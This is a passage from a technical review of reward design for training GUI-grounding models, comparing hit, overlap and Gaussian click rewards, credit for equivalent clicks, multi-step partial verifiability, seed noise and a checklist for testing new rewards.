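Zhang and colleagues found a lower figure. They gave Gemini 500 clicks that had landed on an element other than the target, and in 94% of cases it classified the labelled element as the only correct one. The other 6% includes wrong labels and unclear instructions as well as valid alternatives. Part of the difference may be because two of their five datasets, ScreenSpot-Pro and UI-Vision, consist mainly of desktop software, where duplicates are rare. Gemini also worked from screenshots, where it can be hard to tell that two links open the same page.

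### Crediting equivalent clicks in the reward

If box scoring rejects so many good clicks, training with it should penalise those clicks. Suppose three of eight clicks land on the labelled link, four land on an identical link elsewhere and one is wrong. The hit reward gives the four clicks on the identical link an advantage of −0.77, the same as the wrong click. A reward that credits both links gives all seven good clicks +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65.

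To test whether this matters, Yuan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Gitea with the plain hit reward, and again with a reward that also credited clicks in the box of any equivalent element. A third version kept the plain reward but used the recipe from *GUI-Libra*. They trained each version with three random seeds. The table gives average accuracy, judged by the click's effect on the first two test sets and by the labelled box on the others.

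| Training | Gitea, new layouts | Oscar | ScreenSpot-v2 | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 91.0% | 75.0% | 83.7% |
| Hit reward | 85.2% | 89.6% | 80.5% | 86.5% |
| Equivalent clicks credited | 85.0% | 89.7% | 80.4% | 86.7% |
| *GUI-Libra* recipe | 84.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 86.7% |

Crediting equivalent clicks changed the average by less than a quarter of a point on every test set, and the effect was positive for some seeds and negative for others. All three kinds of training slightly lowered accuracy on the shop, which the model never saw in training.

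The difference is small partly because only 313 of the 1,589 training items had an equivalent element. On the other items, the two rewards are almost always identical.

The model also had little left to learn about duplicates. On 96 held-out items where several elements matched the instruction and had the same effect, the untrained model clicked one of them 92% of the time. Every trained model did so 100% of the time, but chose the labelled copy in only 27% to 29% of cases. Yuan and colleagues describe the missing credit for clicks on unlabelled copies as label noise that averages out. If the label marks the third link on one page and the first on another, the penalties don't consistently favour any position.

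Even a consistent preference among equivalent links would do little harm. If annotators always marked the top link, the model might learn to click that one, which works as well as the others.

The test left little room for improvement and used a small model and about 400 updates, so it doesn't rule out a benefit elsewhere. For ordinary grounding, though, a developer has little reason to build a map of equivalent clicks for training. The map is more useful for testing, since Yuan and colleagues estimate that box scoring understates accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 by 0.2 to 1.8 points, depending on the model.

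### Missing credit over many steps

*GUI-Libra* argues that incomplete labels do more damage when an agent has to carry out a whole task. To find a product, for instance, an agent could use the search bar or browse a category. A recording of the task shows only one of these, and a reward based on it gives 0 to the other. *GUI-Libra* calls such a reward partially verifiable, because a 1 reliably means the action was valid but a 0 doesn't mean it was wrong.

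This also weakens the link between matching recorded actions and completing tasks. Under certain assumptions, *GUI-Libra* proves that the chance J of completing a task satisfies

$$J \ge 1 - H\,C\,(1 - M - \eta)$$

H is the maximum number of steps, M is how often the agent matches the recorded action, and η is how often it takes a different but valid action. C measures how much more often some screens come up for the agent than in the recordings, and equals 1 when there is no mismatch.

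Suppose H is 10, C is 1 and two agents each match the recording 90% of the time. Half of the first agent's mismatches are valid actions, while all of the second agent's are errors. The formula then guarantees success rates of at least 50% and 0%, respectively, even though both agents have the same score on the usual accuracy measure. With a single step, the guarantees would be 95% and 90%, so whether the mismatches are valid would matter much less.

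The recipe tries to limit the damage with a KL penalty and with a factor that shrinks the negative advantages:

$$\lambda = \min(\lambda_0 + \kappa\,\hat{p},\ 1)$$

Here p̂ is the share of the group that matched the recorded action, and λ₀ and κ are settings. When few answers match, the others are more likely to include valid alternatives, so the penalty is smaller. In the earlier group with three matches out of eight, setting λ₀ and κ to 0.5, as Yuan and colleagues did, reduces the penalty from −0.77 to −0.53, and the wrong click gets the same reduction as the four good ones.

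This rule treats rewarded answers as more reliable than penalised ones, the reverse of the approach that worked for pseudo-labels on ScreenSpot-Pro. Rewards for matching a pseudo-label are unreliable because the label may be in the wrong place. With recorded actions, the penalties are unreliable, since the recorded action is usually valid but may not be the only valid one. A developer should therefore find out which fault is more common before giving less weight to either kind of answer.

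In *GUI-Libra*'s experiments, a light KL penalty raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of live phone tasks, from 21.7% to 25.2%. Training rewards were nearly the same with and without it. A penalty 50 times as strong lowered the rate to 20.0%. Across saved versions of the models, the correlation between step accuracy and task success was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without.

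Scaling the negative advantages raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 39.1% to 42.6% on AndroidWorld and from 22.2% to 24.4% on a set of locally hosted websites. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks, so the gain there is about four tasks. *GUI-Libra* also notes that the scaling is sensitive to its settings.

These results support cautious updates in multi-step training, but they are only indirect evidence about missing credit, because none of the runs gave credit for valid alternatives. A KL penalty can also help for other reasons, such as preventing the model from settling on one behaviour too early.

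They are also compatible with the null result on Gitea. When two links lead to the same page, favouring one does no harm. But searching and browsing lead to different screens, and an agent trained to avoid one may have no alternative when the other fails.

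## Comparing rewards and checking that a change helped

The most useful evidence for choosing a reward would come from training the same model on the same data with each of the hit, distance, overlap and Gaussian rewards. No published study appears to have compared all four this way. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025), which introduces a large set of labelled desktop screenshots, mentions a systematic study of reward designs as possible later work. The existing comparisons are smaller, and some seem to contradict each other.

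### Four studies that changed the reward

The first table gives the conditions of four experiments that varied the reward while trying to keep the rest of the training the same.

| Study | Starting model | Training | Output | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2,000 web and desktop examples | Box for IoU, point for the other rewards | Output type |
| *GTA1* | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | About 70,000 examples | Point, plus a box prediction for the IoU reward | Output type, and written reasoning with the format reward |
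| *GUI-G²* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | About 100,000 examples | Box | Nothing reported |
| Lei and colleagues | UI-TARS-1.5-7B, already taught to use tools | 400 steps | Tool calls, then a click | Nothing reported |

The second table gives the accuracies in per cent. OSWorld-G is a benchmark of 564 items from a Linux desktop, scored mostly by hits. Lei and colleagues report their result only as a curve, so it isn't in the table.

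| Study and reward | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang: IoU above 0.5 | 79.9 | | | |
| Kang: continuous IoU | 81.6 | | | |
| Kang: within 80 pixels of the centre | 82.7 | | | |
| Kang: hit | 83.4 | | | |
| *GTA1*: hit | | 92.4 | 50.1 | 67.7 |
| *GTA1*: hit and IoU | | 89.2 | 42.2 | 59.2 |
| *GTA1*: hit and format | | 93.2 | 46.9 | 67.0 |
| *GTA1*: hit, IoU and format | | 89.3 | 44.5 | 59.9 |
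| *GUI-G²*: hit | | 87.4 | | |
| *GUI-G²*: IoU above 0.5 | | 85.8 | | |
| *GUI-G²*: hit and IoU | | 86.5 | | |
| *GUI-G²*: Gaussian point and coverage | | 93.3 | | |

The hit reward produced better clicks than the box-overlap (IoU) reward in Kang and colleagues' study and in *GUI-G²*. Adding IoU to the hit reward lowered accuracy in *GTA1* and *GUI-G²*. Zhou and colleagues also found that an IoU reward made clicks worse.

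The loss from adding an IoU reward ranges from 0.9 points in *GUI-G²* to 8.5 on OSWorld-G in *GTA1*. The models' output types may explain part of this difference. The model in *GUI-G²* predicted a box under every reward, so adding IoU didn't change its task. *GTA1* started from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an agent that normally answers with a click, and the IoU reward also required it to predict a box. With both rewards, it scored 59.2% on OSWorld-G, 5 points below the starting model. This is strong evidence against combining the rewards for this model, but weaker evidence against overlap rewards for models that already predict boxes.

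The format reward in *GTA1* is harder to judge. Adding it to the hit reward lowered accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro by 3.2 points, but adding it to the hit and IoU rewards raised accuracy by 2.3 points. The reward also made the model reason before answering, so neither number measures the effect of syntax alone. *GTA1* notes that models trained with and without reasoning often succeed on different items, and suggests unstable training as a possible cause.

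### Why the hit reward did well in one study and badly in another

*GTA1* concludes that the hit reward works best, while *GUI-G²* finds the Gaussian reward 5.9 points better. The two conclusions don't strictly conflict, because *GTA1* never tried a Gaussian reward. It is unclear, though, why the hit reward improved the model in *GTA1* but not the one in *GUI-G²*.

*GUI-G²* lists Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 88.8% on ScreenSpot-v2 before training. The model scored 87.4% after training on 100,000 examples with the hit reward, so the training apparently made it slightly worse. *GTA1*'s starting model went from 89.7% to 92.4% with the same kind of reward. Kang and colleagues also used it to improve a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL by 10.8 points on their own test, with 2,000 examples.

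The control experiment with random rewards makes the *GUI-G²* baseline look even stranger. In one run, each answer received a random number between 0 and 1, and accuracy fell from 90.6% to 87.9% over 3,000 steps. In another, each answer received 0 or 1 with equal probability, and accuracy fell from 88.6% to 84.5%. The model trained on real hits finished half a point below the first of these runs.

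*GUI-G²* uses this control to show that grounding needs a meaningful reward. The result also suggests that training in this setup can weaken the model's existing ability, and that the hit reward provided too little useful signal to offset this loss. The Gaussian reward did provide enough, since it raised accuracy 4.5 points above the untrained model.

The results for desktop icons are another sign that something was wrong with the baseline. In *GUI-G²*, the hit reward left accuracy on them at 72.1%, while the Gaussian reward reached 89.3%. But in *GTA1*, a model trained with the plain hit reward also reached 89.3%, up from 80.7%. So the hit reward can produce large gains on the same kind of items where it seemed to fail in *GUI-G²*.

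Batch size is one possible cause. *GUI-G²* reports a global batch size of 8, compared with 256 in *GTA1*. If three quarters of the groups are zero-signal under the hit reward, a batch of eight instructions contains two useful groups on average, and about 10% of such batches contain none. A batch of 256 contains about 64 useful groups. A Gaussian reward produces some signal in nearly every group, so a small batch would hurt it less. Another possible cause is that *GTA1* removed misaligned labels before training. Neither paper tests these explanations.

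The Gaussian reward's lead in *GUI-G²* depends heavily on the baseline. If the hit reward had gained 2.7 points over the untrained model, as it did in *GTA1*, it would have reached 91.5%, and by a rough calculation the Gaussian reward would have been ahead by 1.8 points instead of 5.9.

### Extra credit inside the target

The comparison in Lei and colleagues asks a narrower question, whether central hits should earn more than hits near the edge. Their alternative to the plain hit reward is

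$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + b\,(1-m)^{\gamma} & \text{for a hit} \\ 0 & \text{for a miss} \end{cases}$$

where m is the same Chebyshev distance that UI-AGILE uses, 0 at the centre of the box and 1 at its edge. The setting b is the largest possible bonus, and γ, which is at least 1, controls how sharply the bonus concentrates at the centre. With b = 0.5 and γ = 2, a click at the centre earns 1.5, one halfway to the edge earns 1.125 and one on the edge earns 1.

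After training levelled off, accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro was marginally lower with the bonus than without it. UI-AGILE's reward has nearly the same shape, but Lian and colleagues credit it with a gain of about 3.4 points on the same benchmark. Differences in the settings could matter, since Lei and colleagues' model zooms in with tools, which probably makes the target easier to hit off-centre, and their click reward has a weight of only 0.3. Changing the balance between two of the tool rewards had a much larger effect than the bonus.

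*Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* reaches a different conclusion. Its developers tried binary and continuous rewards, then chose a reward with six levels because it performed best. The levels depend on a normalised distance s from the edge of the box, positive inside and negative outside:

| Position of the click | Reward |
|---|---|
| Inside, s at least 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Inside, s from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
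| Inside, s below 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Outside, s from −0.1 to 0 | −0.1 |
| Outside, s from −0.5 to −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Outside, s below −0.5 | −1.0 |

For a hit, s is the distance to the nearest edge divided by half the box's diameter. For a miss, it is the distance to the box divided by the largest distance possible on that screenshot.

If "diameter" has its usual meaning, the diagonal, this oddly gives even the best click on a wide element a low reward. On a search bar 600 pixels wide and 40 high, the best possible click is 20 pixels from the nearest edge, and half the diagonal is 301 pixels, so s is 0.07 and the click earns only 0.1. A click can earn the full 1.0 only if the box's longer side is less than about 1.7 times its shorter side.

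The gap in reward between a perfect click and a near miss is 1.1 on a square icon but 0.2 on the search bar. The training here used RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the search bar produces much weaker updates. GRPO, a related method, does divide by the standard deviation, which would hide much of the difference. Dividing the click's distance by half the box's shorter side would remove the problem.

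The gain from choosing the best of the three rewards was probably small. The models had already been trained on 700,000 supervised examples, and the whole reinforcement learning stage added between 1.1 and 2.7 points on ScreenSpot-v2 and ScreenSpot-Pro.

### Comparisons between finished models

Papers also compare rewards through the scores of finished models trained with them. *GUI-G²* argues this way that its Gaussian reward is better than SE-GUI's distance reward. Its model scored 93.3% on ScreenSpot-v2, and SE-GUI scored 90.3%. On ScreenSpot-Pro, where precise clicking should matter most, the scores were 47.5% and 47.3%, a difference of about three items.

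Lei and colleagues list about 3,000 training examples for SE-GUI, compared with the 100,000 in *GUI-G²*. GUI-G²'s three-point lead on ScreenSpot-v2 could come from the extra data, and SE-GUI's near tie on ScreenSpot-Pro is arguably more impressive.

The abstract of *GUI-G²* reports a 24.7% improvement over UI-TARS-72B on ScreenSpot-Pro. This is a relative gain, from 38.1% to 47.5%, or 9.4 percentage points. The 4.1% and 3.3% gains on the other two benchmarks are also relative, equal to 3.6 and 3.0 points.

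The starting model can matter more than any of these rewards. Lei and colleagues used their method to train two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS-1.5. After training, Qwen2.5-VL reached 38.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro and UI-TARS-1.5 reached 52.8%.

Even the score of an unchanged model depends on who tests it. The table shows pairs of published scores for the same models.

| Model | Benchmark | Lower score | Higher score |
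|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | ScreenSpot-Pro | 16.1% | 29.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | ScreenSpot-Pro | 38.7% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ScreenSpot | 72.6% | 84.7% |
| SE-GUI-7B | ScreenSpot-v2 | 68.9% | 90.3% |
| GTA1-7B | ScreenSpot-v2 | 92.4% | 93.4% |

*Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* reports both numbers in the first pair, one with the model's ordinary prompt and one in an "agent mode". The other differences probably also come from prompts, image sizes or how a program reads the coordinates. SE-GUI's 68.9% is so low, though, that the test may not have suited the model.

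Such differences can determine whether training appears to have helped. GTA1-7B, which was trained from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, scored 50.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro. That is 11.4 points above the lower score for the starting model, but only 0.5 above the higher one. Anyone comparing rewards therefore needs to measure the starting model themselves, using the same code as for every other score.

### How much of a difference is noise?

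Two runs with the same reward produce different models because the random seed affects which answers the model samples. When Yuan and colleagues tested credit for equivalent clicks, the best and worst of their three runs with the hit reward differed by 1.3 points on ScreenSpot-v2, and runs with the equivalent-click reward differed by up to 2.6 points.

A single run can therefore be misleading even when its result is statistically significant. With the first seed, the equivalent-click reward beat the hit reward by 1.42 points (p = 0.03 in a test on the individual items). With the third seed, the hit reward won by the same margin (p = 0.02). Averaged over three seeds, the two rewards were 0.08 points apart. The tests were valid for the models they compared, but each covered only one model per reward.

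The limited number of test items adds a second kind of noise. Because both models answer the same questions, the fair comparison looks only at items that exactly one of them gets right. If those make up a share c of n items, and the difference in accuracy is δ, the 95% interval extends about

$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{c - \delta^2}{n}}$$

either way. GTA1-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B disagree in this sense on 8.0% of the 1,272 items in ScreenSpot-v2, which gives 1.55 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate tests would give about 2 points, so the pairing makes the comparison more precise. Yuan and colleagues got half-widths between 1.26 and 1.54 points for three pairs of strong models by resampling the items 10,000 times.

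Published differences are often no larger than this. In 58 comparisons from 28 recent papers, Yuan and colleagues found that the median gap between a new model and the strongest earlier one of its size was 1.15 points. The new model was ahead in 38 comparisons, but in 21 of those its lead was no larger than the 1.42-point lead that reversed with another seed. The median difference in ablations, where papers usually test their rewards, was 1.2 points. Gains over untrained models were larger, with a median of 4.0 points, so training clearly helps.

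None of the 29 papers in their survey reported how much ScreenSpot-v2 scores varied between runs. Lin and colleagues report a smaller spread for GUI-AC, which suggests that noise depends on the recipe, so a developer can't safely rely on another paper's estimate.

Small changes in settings can affect scores as much as changing the reward. Kang and colleagues lost 3.5 points when they raised the group size from six to eight, the same as the gap between the best and worst rewards in their comparison. Stating the screenshot's resolution in the prompt during both training and testing lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 83.7%, while stating it only during testing raised accuracy to 88.0%.

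The next table compares the main reward effects with the 2.6-point seed range. That range comes from a small model tested on ScreenSpot-v2, so it is only a rough guide for larger models and other benchmarks.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Above 2.6? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GTA1*: hit over hit and IoU | 3.2 on v2, 7.9 on Pro, 8.5 on OSWorld-G | Yes, on all three | Output type changed |
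| *GTA1*: hit over hit and format | −0.8 on v2, 3.2 on Pro, 0.7 on OSWorld-G | Only on Pro | Reasoning changed |
| *GUI-G²*: Gaussian over hit | 5.9 on v2 | Yes | Hit reward ended below the untrained model |
| *GUI-G²*: hit over thresholded IoU | 1.6 on v2 | No | One run each |
| Kang: hit over thresholded IoU | 3.5 on ScreenSpot | Yes | Output type changed |
| Kang: hit over continuous IoU | 1.8 on ScreenSpot | No | Output type changed |
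| Kang: hit over fixed radius | 0.7 on ScreenSpot | No | One score each |

The drop from adding IoU in *GTA1* is the least likely to be noise, because it is large and appears on three benchmarks. The Gaussian reward's lead over the hit reward is also too large to be ordinary seed noise, but its true size is unknown because the baseline was weak. The 3.7-point drop from using a distance reward with pseudo-labels also exceeds the seed range, though it may not carry over to human labels. The other differences are small enough that repeating the experiment could reverse them.

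### Where leading models stand in late 2026

If one family of rewards were much better than the others, it should have begun to dominate the top of the benchmarks. The table lists several strong models and the location reward each one used. Yuan and colleagues measured the ScreenSpot-v2 scores for UI-Venus-1.5 and GTA1-7B in late 2026, and the others come from the models' developers.

| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | Location reward |
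|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-1.5 | 96.3% (8-billion-parameter version) | 69.6% | Hit |
| GTA1-32B | 95.2% | 63.6% | Hit |
| AdaZoom-GUI, with zooming | 94.5% | 70.6% | Hit and IoU |
| GTA1-7B | 93.4% | 50.1% | Hit |
| GUI-G2-7B | 93.3% | 47.5% | Gaussian |

UI-Venus-1.5 leads GTA1-7B by about three points on ScreenSpot-v2, a difference well outside the paired interval. The lead shrinks to an estimated 1.7 points if clicks that have the same effect as clicking the target also count as correct.

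On ScreenSpot-Pro, the models with the highest scores zoom in before clicking. Yao and colleagues' cropping model reached 81.1%, though supervised training alone had already brought it to 78.6%. In Pei and colleagues' AdaZoom-GUI, zooming added 9 points without any change to the model's training, more than any reward change did in the controlled comparisons.

The hit reward is the most common choice among these models, either alone or with other terms. Developers may choose it as much for its simplicity as for its results, but it has no obvious disadvantage.

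### Testing a new reward

Anyone proposing a different reward can avoid most of these problems with a small experiment. Yuan and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter model in about an hour per run on eight consumer graphics cards, so comparing two rewards with three seeds each would take about six hours.

1. **Measure the untrained model first.** Use the prompt, image size and coordinate parser that the trained models will use. Then train with the plain hit reward and check that it improves on this score. If it doesn't, find out why before comparing it with anything else.

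2. **Change only the reward.** Both versions need the same prompt, data, output type, group size, batch size and KL penalty. When one of the rewards requires a box, the model should predict a box under both, with the box's centre as the click. A third version that predicts a point and uses the hit reward shows whether the box was worth having at all.

The advantage calculation also has to stay the same, because it can change the effect of a reward. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* replaces only this calculation, giving more weight to rare high rewards. Suppose one click in a group of eight earns 1.0, three earn 0.8 and four earn 0.2. Under GRPO, the best click gets 1.7 times the advantage of each of the next three. With the paper's calculation, it gets five times as much.

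3. **Give the baseline the same tuning.** *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) illustrates the danger with dense rewards for text reasoning. Their gains came early in training, and standard GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of them. A dense click reward could show the same pattern, because more groups contribute to each update. The hit reward should therefore get a run with a higher learning rate.

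The same study found that a reward that outperformed GRPO after the same number of updates was 14.3 points behind it when both had generated the same number of tokens. Most click rewards take almost no compute, so this matters mainly for methods that sample extra answers, such as UI-AGILE's repeated attempts on cropped screenshots. Those methods need to be compared with a baseline that uses the same amount of compute.

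4. **Log what the reward is supposed to change.** The hit rate on held-out items is the main result. The median distance from the click to the target's centre, divided by the target's size, shows whether clicks are moving closer. If the model predicts boxes, the ratio of predicted to target area reveals shrinking or growth.

The share of zero-signal groups needs to be measured for both the full reward and the hit term alone. The first measurement shows how often the new reward adds a signal, and the second shows whether the model is hitting more of its training targets. If a distance reward works by giving a signal to groups without a hit, its gains should be largest on items that the starting model missed in all eight attempts, and a gain that appears only on easy items needs another explanation.

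5. **Train each reward with three seeds and publish every score.** The stopping point and the main test should be settled beforehand. Yuan and colleagues recorded their rules in advance, which is why they treated their first positive result on ScreenSpot-v2 as something to confirm. The two additional seeds then averaged 0.83 points in the opposite direction.

Three seeds can show that a result is unstable, but they are too few to confirm a small difference between rewards. Yuan and colleagues give six ScreenSpot-v2 scores for their two main rewards, which imply a 95% interval of about ±2.5 points on the difference in averages. Narrowing that to ±1 point would take around eleven runs per reward. Using another test set may take less compute, since the same models varied by less than a point on Mind2Web.

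6. **Report a paired interval.** For every test item, average the hits over the three seeds for each reward and subtract one average from the other. Resample the items many times, keeping items from the same screenshot together, and take the middle 95% of the resulting differences. This interval covers the choice of test items but not the choice of seeds, so the range across seeds belongs beside it.
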